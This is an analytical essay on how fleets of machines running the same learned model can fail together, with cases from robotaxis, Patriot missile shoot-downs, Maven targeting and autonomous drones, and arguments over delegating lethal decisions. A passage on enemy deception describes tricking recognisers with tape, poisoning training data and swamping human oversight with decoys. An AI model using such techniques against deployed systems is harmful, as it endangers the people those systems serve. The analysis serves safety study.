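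Learned models can carry dormant faults of the same kind, triggered by weather or an unusual vehicle. Suppose an update makes each car fail on an extra 1% of days, whatever the conditions. A one-week trial with 50 cars has a 97% chance of including at least one such failure. But if the update fails only on the 1% of days when conditions shift, a two-week trial in one city has only a 13% chance of including such a day. As in road testing, extra cars in the same city don't help. Running the trial in 20 cities raises the chance to 94% if their conditions vary independently, but it helps little with a condition that appears everywhere at once, such as a new kind of road sign.

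When an update is meant to fix a fault, each extra week of testing leaves the rest of the fleet running with that fault. Rolling back the update restores the fault, and it doesn't prevent failures in snow if the old and new weights both fail there.

### Running different models side by side

Detectors, remote staff and staged releases leave most of the fleet running the same weights. The alternative is to give groups of units different models. Whether this helps depends on how many models there are and how harm grows with the number of failures.

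Suppose the operator splits the 1,000 units between two equally good models that have bad days independently. A bad day causes about 150 failures instead of 300, but bad days come about twice as often. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm falls by about half. But a city that can tow only 50 cars a day comes to a standstill on about seven days a year instead of three or four. With eight such models, a typical bad day causes fewer than 40 failures, and the city comes to a standstill only about once a year, mostly when two models have a bad day together.

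These figures are optimistic, because experiments show that different models often err on the same inputs. The extra upkeep is more certain, since each model needs its own training, repairs and safety tests. In a fleet split eight ways, each model also gets only an eighth of the fleet's driving experience. If the extra models are less accurate than the best one, the fleet has more failures on ordinary days.

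Another safeguard is to run two models in every unit and stop the unit when they disagree. If each model errs on 1% of decisions and they never err together, the unit catches every error but stops on 2% of decisions. Those stops add to the queue for human help. The unit does not stop if both models make the same mistake.

### A guarantee for models trained on one dataset

Training several models is much cheaper if they can all use the same data. Cohen and colleagues ask how far such models can avoid failing together. They define a *conjunctive error* as all k models getting the same input wrong. They aim to produce k individually accurate models whose chance of a conjunctive error falls exponentially as k grows.

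Their method runs one training procedure k times on the same data with fresh random seeds. The procedure must be *pointwise replicable*. This means that if the seed stays the same and the data are a new sample from the same source, the answer to a given input stays the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the chance that a single trained model gets the input wrong. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset,

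chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k.

The proof separates two kinds of seeds that can cause an error. Some seeds give the wrong answer on most datasets. Since each of these is wrong more than half the time and the overall error is at most q, they make up at most 2q of all seeds. Other seeds usually give the right answer but are wrong on the current dataset. Replicability keeps these errors rare, so on most datasets they affect at most a fraction √ρ of seeds. A fresh seed is therefore wrong with probability at most 2q + √ρ, and a conjunctive error requires all k seeds to be wrong.

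If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the bracket equals 20%. For at least 90% of datasets, three models trained on the same dataset then all fail on the input with probability at most 0.8%, and five with probability at most 0.03%. Three models trained on separate datasets would all fail with probability 0.0125%.

A stable training procedure produces useful variety. If new data rarely change the model's answer, most errors must come from the random seed, and training again with a new seed can avoid them.

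The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions with a fixed right answer, and only inputs on which a single model is wrong less than half the time. It also assumes that the training data come from the same distribution as the inputs the models will receive in use. This assumption matters most for a fleet, because the theorem guarantees nothing when conditions shift.

Replicability also requires a lot of data, and the amount grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ². Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers who don't need replicability for another reason use a simpler method, which is to collect k times as much data and train each model on its own share.

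Separate data don't remove errors from a shared base model. Suppose one in ten possible base models has a blind spot that makes every model built on it wrong half the time on some input, and the other nine cause no errors there. Three models built on the same base all fail with probability 10% × (1/2)^3, or 1.25%. Three models built on separately trained bases all fail with probability 5% × 5% × 5%, or 0.0125%, which is a hundred times lower. A company that fine-tunes three versions of one purchased model may therefore get much less protection than it expects.

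### Which failures each safeguard addresses

The table compares the safeguards on four kinds of joint failure.

| Cause of the failure | Detector | Asking a person | Staged release | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update that fails at once | Seldom helps | Seldom helps | Stops it early | Limit it to one group of units |
| A new condition that makes the model unsure | Often helps | Helps if few units ask at once | Helps only if the condition occurs during the trial | Help if another model copes |
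| A new condition that the model confidently misreads | Helps if the features reveal it | No help, because the unit doesn't ask | Helps only if the condition occurs during the trial | Help if another model copes |
| Too many requests for human help | Can add to them | Is the cause | Seldom helps | Help if their requests peak at different times |

No safeguard in the table covers every type of failure, and adding safeguards can create new problems. A more sensitive detector catches more unfamiliar scenes but sends more requests to the same staff. An operator therefore needs to test the safeguards together, with as many requests as staff would receive on a bad day.

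A supervisor can reduce the load by making a single decision for the whole fleet. When alarms surge across a city, the supervisor can order every unit to pull over, or narrow the operating limits, as Waymo did after one car drove into a flooded road. This replaces thousands of rushed decisions with one that the supervisor can consider for several minutes. However, the supervisor could also stop every unit by mistake. That risk would be acceptable for taxis that can park safely, but much greater for ambulances or aircraft.

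## Military tests and accidents

Less public information exists about military systems than about robotaxis, and only some of it concerns learned models. The best-documented accidents involve Patriot, a US air-defence system that classified targets using rules engineers had written. Most published accuracy figures for learned target recognition are for software that advises people. Drones with learned guidance are the closest thing to a fleet of weapons that run the same learned model, but much of the public information about them comes from their manufacturers.

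### Two shoot-downs in eleven days

A Patriot battery's computer classifies each object on its radar, for example as an aircraft or a type of missile. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet as it began its descent towards a base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot system had misidentified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery's crew.

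The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, to cover the many models available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado also failed to identify itself. Military aircraft answer a radio query with a code to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's equipment for sending the encrypted code had a fault that the airmen didn't know about, probably in its power supply. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the missile battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery and knew little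 about what else was in the sky.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. (A 2026 paper by ARI, a US advocacy group, gives less than ten seconds, but the one-minute figure comes from the inquiry.) If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The US investigation put more weight on the aircraft's equipment. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it blamed the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the existing rules.

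Commanders then added a safeguard, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so none could fire until somebody made it ready. On 2 April, eleven days after the first accident, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

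Accounts of the second accident differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the official summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery also mistook the jet for a missile. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

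In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a third version, from a 2019 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it independently. The accounts differ on who or what launched the missiles, but in all of them the extra human step did not save the aircraft.

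### What the Patriot accidents show about copies

Engineers had written Patriot's criteria as rules rather than training a model to learn them, so investigators could read the rules and identify the ones that were too broad. A learned model has no such list to inspect. The accidents are still relevant because they show how a shared flaw in a weapon's classifier can cause deaths, and how crews behave when they trust the classifier.

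Conditions also differed from what the designers expected. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days of fighting, Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US batteries engaged only eleven targets in total. Two of these (18%) were friendly aircraft, destroyed by mistake. Measured against 41,000 sorties, the same two losses are a rate of about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board noted that about 60 batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

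The official account of the F/A-18 also shows why agreement between copies can mislead. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and a battery recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It raises 0.4 false alarms for each real alarm, so 29% of its alarms are false. If a second battery with independent errors confirms an alarm, the chance that it is false drops to about one in 25,000. If the second battery has the same flaw and sees the same thing, its confirmation leaves the chance at 29%.

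Hawley's 2007 report says that operational tests had already shown the Army that targets could be misclassified, but operator training did not include this information. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

The Army's later manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode. Crews still typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The manual-mode rule protects an aircraft only if the computer recognises it as an aircraft. In 2003 the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the rule would have covered neither.

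### A confident failure in an Air Force trial

A US Air Force trial provides more direct evidence, because it tested a learned model. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One, reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental target recogniser did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the recogniser was right about 25% of the time but, in Simpson's words, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

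The article calls the change subtle, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The article doesn't give the accuracy under the original conditions, the number of images or the definition of a correct answer. Simpson blamed the training data instead of the algorithm and wanted the Air Force to keep developing such systems. The figures come from a spoken summary by an officer who was arguing for better data. Later accounts can make them sound firmer. For example, Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the system had scored 25% "in real conditions", which the 2021 article does not say.

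If Simpson's summary is accurate, drones that ran this model and asked for help only when unsure would rarely ask, even though three in four of their identifications would be wrong.

Correcting the training data is harder for weapons than for cars. A robotaxi company can film more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are scarce, so developers increasingly generate artificial images from the real ones they have. If different suppliers start from the same few photographs, the training data for their models may lack the same angles.

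### Maven against human analysts

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to find objects in drone footage. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines images, radar and other intelligence to suggest targets and help plan strikes. According to The Wire China, all US military commands now use it. If one of its recognition models fails to detect a type of object, the error could affect many headquarters at once.

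| Who or what, and where | Reported success rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers identifying tanks | 84% | Bloomberg, 2024 |
| Maven identifying tanks | About 60% | Bloomberg, 2024 |
| Maven identifying tanks in snow | 30% | Bloomberg, 2024 |
| Maven models in Afghanistan | 70% | Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* |
| Maven models in the Philippines | 30% | Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* |

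The Kyiv Independent reports the tank figures and credits Bloomberg, whose numbers Air Force Times traces to Pentagon data. Air Force Times changes "tanks" to "objects" and "snow" to bad weather or poor visibility in general, which makes the result seem broader than it was. The other two figures come from a review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). According to the review, the Afghan models had to find people against dusty yellow ground, while in the Philippines people walked in front of thick green jungle.

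The comparison with soldiers lacks a figure for soldiers in snow, who may also have done worse. A success rate on tanks also leaves out false alarms. The review reports that Maven still produced ten wrong detections per square kilometre examined long after its introduction in Ukraine.

These figures are old and don't measure what current models can do. Maven had already improved a great deal since its first trials in 2017, when it labelled clouds as school buses. In one case in the book, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found the shepherd in less than a second. One video is weak evidence of average performance, but it shows that human attention can also fail.

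The tank figures come from the military and reflect poorly on its own system, so the military is unlikely to have deliberately exaggerated Maven's ability. But officers who want money for better software may have reason to stress its faults. AFCEA reported that in 2024 a general from the 18th Airborne Corps gave the corps's AI system a "C" and said officials would welcome anything better.

Choosing the best models can also reduce variety. In 2021–22, Maven's developers had more than 1,500 algorithms, which they cut to about two dozen for Ukraine. This probably raised average accuracy but left fewer alternatives that might have detected something the chosen models missed. The algorithms had trouble, for example, with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

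People can still catch Maven's errors. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how models label possible targets in live video and people validate the labels. The pace of operations limits how carefully people can check them. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds on average. In an Air Force planning exercise that Breaking Defense reported, AI tools produced ten strike plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and people need time to find those.

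One of the worst mistakes of the Iran war seems to have come from an outdated entry in a shared database rather than from a model's perception. On 28 February 2026, a US missile struck a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Air Force Times cites reports that commanders had used old intelligence that did not show the school. If those reports are right, any person or machine that relied on the same entry could have made the same mistake.

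### Drones that steer themselves to the target

Many drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. With automatic terminal guidance, an operator picks a target in the drone's video, and software then steers the drone for the last part of the flight, even if the link fails. Some systems also search for targets themselves.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. He considers it more useful in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company the reporter interviewed said a human operator always makes the final decision to strike.

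This evidence comes closest to a fleet of learned weapons in combat, but it is weak. Matviyuk didn't say how many flights there were. Matviyuk's company sells semi-autonomous drones, so it benefits if buyers see the human operator as necessary and responsible. The estimate also covers only missed targets, not how often the software would have chosen a civilian car.

Shared software can make a fleet of drones much more likely to miss a target. If a commander sends ten drones after one camouflaged vehicle and each has a 45% chance of recognising it, the chance that at least one does is 99.7% if their errors are independent. If they all run the same model, they may all miss the vehicle, and that chance can be as low as 45%.

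The United States is building weapons that rely more heavily on such software. According to the review of Manson's book, Maven's algorithms now run inside weapons as well as on distant servers. Its examples include Goalkeeper, an attack drone, and Whiplash, a jet ski packed with explosives, each of which could find and attack targets on its own. The Air Force is also developing drone wingmen for its pilots, and Breaking Defense (2025) showed two competing designs. Neither source gives failure rates, which an outsider would need to judge the risk of a joint failure.

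### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Unlike bad weather, an enemy looks for conditions that make weapons fail and tries to create them at the worst moment. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* quotes his objection that such software depends on assumptions about enemy weapons, and that "the enemy can change some of them on the day of battle".

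The averages used for ordinary fleets are unreliable when an enemy can choose when failures happen. In the example of 1,000 units, an enemy who can create the shifted conditions will do so on the day of an attack, and 300 units will fail. Operators also cannot learn about a trick the enemy is saving from a thousand peacetime days without failures, and the enemy has more reason to save a trick that works well.

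Methods of deception range from old-fashioned camouflage to changes that people would hardly notice. ARI describes experiments in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image recogniser read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy might also tamper with training data so that a model learns to misidentify some kind of vehicle. As in the Go experiments, a weakness found in one copy can be exploited in the others.

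The enemy could also use cheap decoys against drones that refer uncertain cases to human operators. Hundreds of requests could arrive at once, creating the kind of queue that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. If the drones attack without waiting for an answer, they would use up weapons on the decoys.

To use deception, the enemy must learn what fools the model, produce it in quantity and keep it working in mud and rain. ARI's argument that people recognise attacks that algorithms miss is stronger for tape on a road sign than for a convincing inflatable tank, because good decoys can fool people too.

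A long war also gives developers time to adapt. ARI reports that Maven performed poorly at first in Ukraine because its training images came mostly from Afghanistan and the surrounding region, so the United States collected satellite images of Ukraine and retrained it. Parnas made a similar point about older software, which programmers corrected aboard ships and in army trucks during the Vietnam War. But he expected a nuclear missile attack to last only 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for repairs. A swarm of drones might finish its attack even sooner.

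### Mistakes that nobody reports

Developers can correct a shared error only after someone notices it. When a robotaxi enters a closed lane, its cameras record the scene, workers see it happen, and the company recovers the car. An attack drone usually destroys itself along with its target, often in enemy-held territory. Even when a crew is present, it may not know what it hit. Hawley doubts that the Patriot crew knew for certain it had engaged the F/A-18.

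The Patriot accidents were unusually easy to investigate because the victims were on the same side. British investigators had the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder, and could interview witnesses from both countries. Even so, the public summary took about 14 months, and the findings on the F/A-18 took more than 20. If a weapon hits a civilian lorry behind enemy lines, investigators may have no wreckage to examine and no safe way to interview witnesses. Public records therefore probably overstate the share of mistakes that involve friendly aircraft.

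Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target in 10% of strikes, and investigators establish what happened in only 5% of strikes, chosen at random. After 100 strikes, it has probably hit about ten wrong targets, but there is a 61% chance that investigators have found none of them. If they could check every strike, the chance of finding none would be less than one in 30,000.

The US military's capacity to assess civilian casualties has recently shrunk. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in 2026 that the US Defense Secretary had cut the staff of the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection by about 90%, and reduced the casualty assessment team at the command responsible for Iran from ten people to one. Routine procedures can also destroy useful data. When Maven's developers wanted to train a model to find submarines, they discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's patrol aircraft were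 wiped after every mission.

Commanders can stop a whole fleet when they suspect a shared flaw, but an army that switches off its air defence may lose the people it protects. That is a more serious loss than the fares a taxi company gives up when it takes its cars off the freeway. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that approval would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done.

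### The missing record of learned fleets

None of these accounts describes a fleet of learned weapons failing together, either by missing a whole class of targets in one battle or by attacking the wrong class, the mass fratricide that weapons analyst Paul Scharre has warned about. This is only weak evidence that no such failure has happened. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, even though it concerns older software and accidents that were already public. A shared error in attack drones could also look like ordinary misses, spread over many units and days, until somebody compared the videos.

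A useful record would list every engagement by one version of the software, with its date, place, conditions and outcome. Someone other than the supplier would check the outcomes. The record would also include each time the weapon correctly did not fire, since without these cases nobody can calculate how often it fails. Armies already collect some of this information. The 18th Airborne Corps, for example, tests its algorithms every 90 days. Publishing the results might help an enemy find weaknesses, but independent inspectors with security clearance could examine them without that risk.

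## Arguments over delegating lethal and irreversible decisions

No public record shows a fleet of weapons running the same learned model failing together, so the debate over letting such weapons decide when to fire relies on argument and on evidence from other machines. The weapons might make fewer mistakes than people overall, but those mistakes might be concentrated in rarer and larger disasters.

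### Scharre's argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compared weapons that choose their own targets with similar weapons that need a person's approval for each one. The argument has six steps:

1. A weapon's risk depends on how likely it is to fail and how much damage it does before someone can correct it.
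2. If a person must approve every target, that person can stop a failing weapon by refusing the next approval.
3. Without that requirement, a failing weapon can keep attacking until someone intervenes or it runs out of ammunition. Removing approval therefore increases the damage from a failure, even if failures become no more likely.
4. Weapons of one type share software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, and the same conditions can make many fail at once.
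5. Testing can't cover every condition that a complex weapon will meet, so some failures will eventually happen.
6. A fleet of autonomous weapons can therefore be more dangerous than weapons under human approval, even if each one makes fewer mistakes.

Scharre defines *damage potential* as the damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. It depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, speed and reach, and on how long people take to intervene. Scharre illustrates it with four weapons that attack radars, two of which are hypothetical drones. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software.

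| Weapon | What a person approves | Time it can search | Wrong targets it can hit before a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A launch at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy, a flying bomb that circles until it finds a radar | A launch into a general area | More than 2.5 hours | 1 |
| Drone that asks before firing | Each target | Long, but it can't fire while searching | 1 |
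| Drone that doesn't ask | The mission | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A Harpy can search more than 30 times as long as a HARM, so the same software fault gives it many more chances to find a wrong target. Scharre also asks armies to add up the potential damage from all weapons of one type operating at once. If 50 drones share a flaw, carry four missiles each and don't ask for approval, they could make 200 wrong strikes. In the worst case, which Scharre calls *mass fratricide*, large numbers of weapons attack their own side because of an enemy's trick, a software error or an untested condition.

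Scharre says that only a very high military need would justify the risk, but does not call for a ban. Where possible, Scharre would have machines do the fast routine work and people approve the targets.

### How well the premises hold up

The evidence that copies share flaws is strong. Every recalled Waymo car had the flawed software, and the strategy that beat one copy of KataGo worked on others. Scharre adds a military example from a retired general's remarks on television. Eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment nearly crashed when all their onboard computers failed as they crossed the International Date Line. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the crossing.

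Knowing that some failures are inevitable does not help an army much, because any failure rate above zero eventually produces a failure, and soldiers have failure rates too. An army needs to know how often failures will happen, and experts can disagree enormously about that. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman's finding that NASA staff put the chance of losing a space shuttle anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with engineers giving the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions after the accident Feynman investigated.

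The evidence that human approval limits damage is mixed. People took part in both fatal Patriot launches and did not prevent them. Scharre replies that the crews could stop firing afterwards, whereas a Patriot that nobody could switch off might have shot down many more aircraft. The danger continued after the first accident. A day later, a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it.

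Approval also limits only the damage each operator can do, not the total across the fleet. If 50 people each control one drone and all trust the software, they could approve 50 wrong strikes before any of them hears about another's mistake, which is much better than 200 but still a mass failure.

### Fewer mistakes on average

In the 2015 essay *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin calls a ban on autonomous weapons premature. Arkin compares these weapons with soldiers as they actually behave, and soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge. Arkin argues that a robot has no such emotions and needn't protect its own life, so it can hold fire until it is surer of its target.

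Scharre partly agrees with Arkin, accepting that people commit atrocities as well as make mistakes and that machines may do better than people under normal conditions. But Arkin's claim is about what robots could achieve. In the 2024 tank-recognition figures, soldiers outperformed Maven, so an army has to measure this advantage before relying on it.

Suppose soldiers operating 1,000 weapons make four wrong strikes a day. Autonomous weapons replacing them make one on an ordinary day, but on one day in 1,000 a shared flaw causes 1,000 wrong strikes. The autonomous weapons average about two a day, half the soldiers' rate. In a 100-day campaign, there is a 90% chance that the flaw never appears and the autonomous weapons make about 100 wrong strikes, compared with the soldiers' 400. If the flaw does appear, they most likely make about 1,100.

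Arkin's conclusion follows if every wrong strike counts equally, because the machines average 200 wrong strikes per campaign. It does not follow if the disaster is more than three times as bad as 1,000 separate mistakes, perhaps because it starts a wider war. This is the case described earlier, where the harm exceeds the sum of single failures.

The conclusion also depends on how rare the disaster is. If it happens more often than about once in 333 days, the machines make more wrong strikes than the soldiers even on average. An army would need about 1,000 days without one, in conditions like those of the war, to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence by the 3/n rule.

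*Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, a 2015 Defense One essay, imagines self-driving cars that prevent 90% of road deaths but not the other 10%, which a human driver could easily have prevented. Scharre puts US road deaths at 30,000 or more a year, so such cars would save at least 27,000 people annually. It would be hard to justify giving up that benefit because a human could easily have prevented the remaining deaths. With autonomous weapons, however, an enemy has a strong incentive to make mistakes happen together. If those mistakes were as scattered as road accidents, the case for the weapons would be just as strong.

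### Whether human variation protects

Scharre argues that the differences between people give an army "an inherent resilience against mass failures". Soldiers in the same situation may reach different conclusions, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

But armies deliberately make soldiers more alike by giving them the same orders and doctrine, and soldiers may also share the same fears. Scharre quotes an Army investigation that criticised a culture among Patriot crews of "trusting the system without question". If every crew has learned to trust the same computer, more crews provide little more independent judgement.

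Shared incentives can also produce shared errors, even without shared software. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, Scharre described VRYAN, a 1980s Soviet system meant to predict a surprise American attack. It used signs such as the amount of blood in US blood banks and the whereabouts of political leaders. The KGB judged its agents by whether they brought in information, so the agents filled the system with bogus data.

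Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether different people make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson's students made many of the same ones, while Xu and colleagues found that errors differed more from person to person as images became harder to recognise. Neither experiment involved frightened people under orders, so the results can't show how much soldiers' errors vary in battle.

Variation among human operators helps most when any one of them can stop the whole fleet. Suppose a shared flaw sends wrong targets to ten operators, each overseeing one weapon and each with a 20% chance of noticing the error. If they judge independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one notices. If their training makes them all miss the same errors, the chance stays at 20%. An operator who notices can protect only one target without the authority and a quick way to halt the other nine weapons, so an army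 that relies on human variation has to give operators both.

### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Soviet doctrine required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to headquarters. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction instead. Satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

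Petrov had reason to doubt the warning, because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and the satellite system was new. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov also called the ground radar crews, who saw nothing. Even so, Petrov later put the chance that the attack was real at 50%.

The case shows that a person can reject a machine's false alarm by using knowledge the machine lacks. Scharre points out that an automatic system would have followed its programming whether or not the attack made sense.

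Petrov's decision doesn't prove that people usually decide this well. One success in one attempt is consistent with a success rate as low as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. No one knows what headquarters would have done if he had reported an attack. An automatic system that required both satellites and radars to detect the missiles would also have rejected this alarm, without any human judgement.

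Petrov's decision is also poor evidence that human variation is protective. Only one officer was deciding that night, so differences between officers could not average out and only made the outcome depend on who was on duty.

Other false alarms add some evidence. Scharre cites a Chatham House report that lists 13 nuclear near misses between 1962 and 2002. In 1979, a training tape left in a US computer looked like a Soviet attack until radar data showed there was none. In 1980, a faulty chip led commanders to tell the US national security adviser that 2,200 missiles were on their way. In 1995, Russia's president had the nuclear briefcase open, ready for a decision, because a Norwegian research rocket resembled a US missile.

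Nobody launched a nuclear weapon in any of the 13 cases. But even if all the cases had been equally dangerous, 13 good outcomes would be consistent with people making the wrong decision about one time in five. The sample also has a selection effect, because a false alarm that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether a modern AI model, which can reason about the stakes, might have judged as well as Petrov. "They might, maybe," Scharre replied, but he questioned how reliably they would do so. Developers have no data from real surprise nuclear attacks to train or test such a model on, though human officers have never practised on a real attack either. Scharre suggests using AI to look for reasons why an alarm might be false and leaving the decision to a person. That would help with errors like the one caused by the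 training tape, but a model that always produced reasons to doubt the alarm could also delay the response to a real attack.

### Limits, repairs and speed

An army can cap the damage from a shared flaw by limiting where a weapon goes, how long it searches, what it attacks and how much ammunition it carries. Scharre's comparison of the HARM and the Harpy supports this, as do the air and missile defence systems with automatic modes that more than 30 countries have acquired. These systems guard bases and vehicles with people in or near them and attack objects rather than people, and their crews can physically switch them off.

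Whether a limit works depends on what enforces it. A drone with one missile can't fire two, however badly its software fails. But an instruction to attack only tanks gives no protection if the drone's flawed recogniser decides what counts as a tank. A geographical limit falls between the two. It doesn't depend on the recogniser, but it may fail if an enemy interferes with navigation. Effective limits also make a weapon less useful; for example, a drone with little fuel can't search a large area.

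Another reply is that one repair corrects every copy, whereas an army would have to retrain thousands of soldiers. Waymo, for example, installed a fix across its fleet in two weeks. But a repair made after a disaster can only prevent later ones, so it helps little when disasters are rare. In the example of the 100-day campaign, fewer than one campaign in 200 has a second disastrous day that a repair could prevent.

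The hardest objection for Scharre to answer is that a slower army may lose. He quotes Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked what the United States should do if rivals turned to autonomous weapons "and their decisions are bad, but they're faster". ARI considers lost communications the strongest case for autonomy, because a drone that needs approval becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio. ARI also points out that a mistake is most dangerous then, because nobody can recall the drone.

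The value of speed depends on the target. A crew may have no time to approve each shot at a salvo of fast missiles. But a few seconds make little difference against people on foot, so Scharre sees little military use for autonomous weapons that target them. Jamming rarely blocks every link. A person in a nearby aircraft may still be able to approve a drone's targets over a short-range link that carries little data. If that link fails, the drone could be limited to attacking targets a person had already approved, or to firing in self-defense.

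ARI proposes that US law guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous strike, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still made the wrong decision. A minimum time doesn't ensure that people check the target properly.

Speed can also create dangers that neither side wants. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to each other. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading after a sudden fall. Scharre fears a "flash war" in which weapons escalate a conflict in the same way, with no regulator to halt it. If both sides remove human approval to keep up with each other, both accept this risk and may gain no advantage.

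### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a similar disagreement led to a legal battle between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The contract prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion.

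*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

One of Anthropic's stated reasons, which Amodei gave publicly, was that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. This leaves open whether later models might be. The government's main stated reason was its authority over military operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, as saying that "our military needs full access to Anthropic’s models" if it builds them into sensitive systems. He added that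 operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". AFPI, a policy group that supported the government in court, objected to a supplier keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

A promise to obey the law doesn't address Amodei's concern, because a use can be lawful even if the model does it badly. But a model's unreliability doesn't establish that its maker, rather than elected officials or military testers, should decide when to use it. The military said during the Iran war that humans make the final decisions, so the dispute was partly about who may set limits in future.

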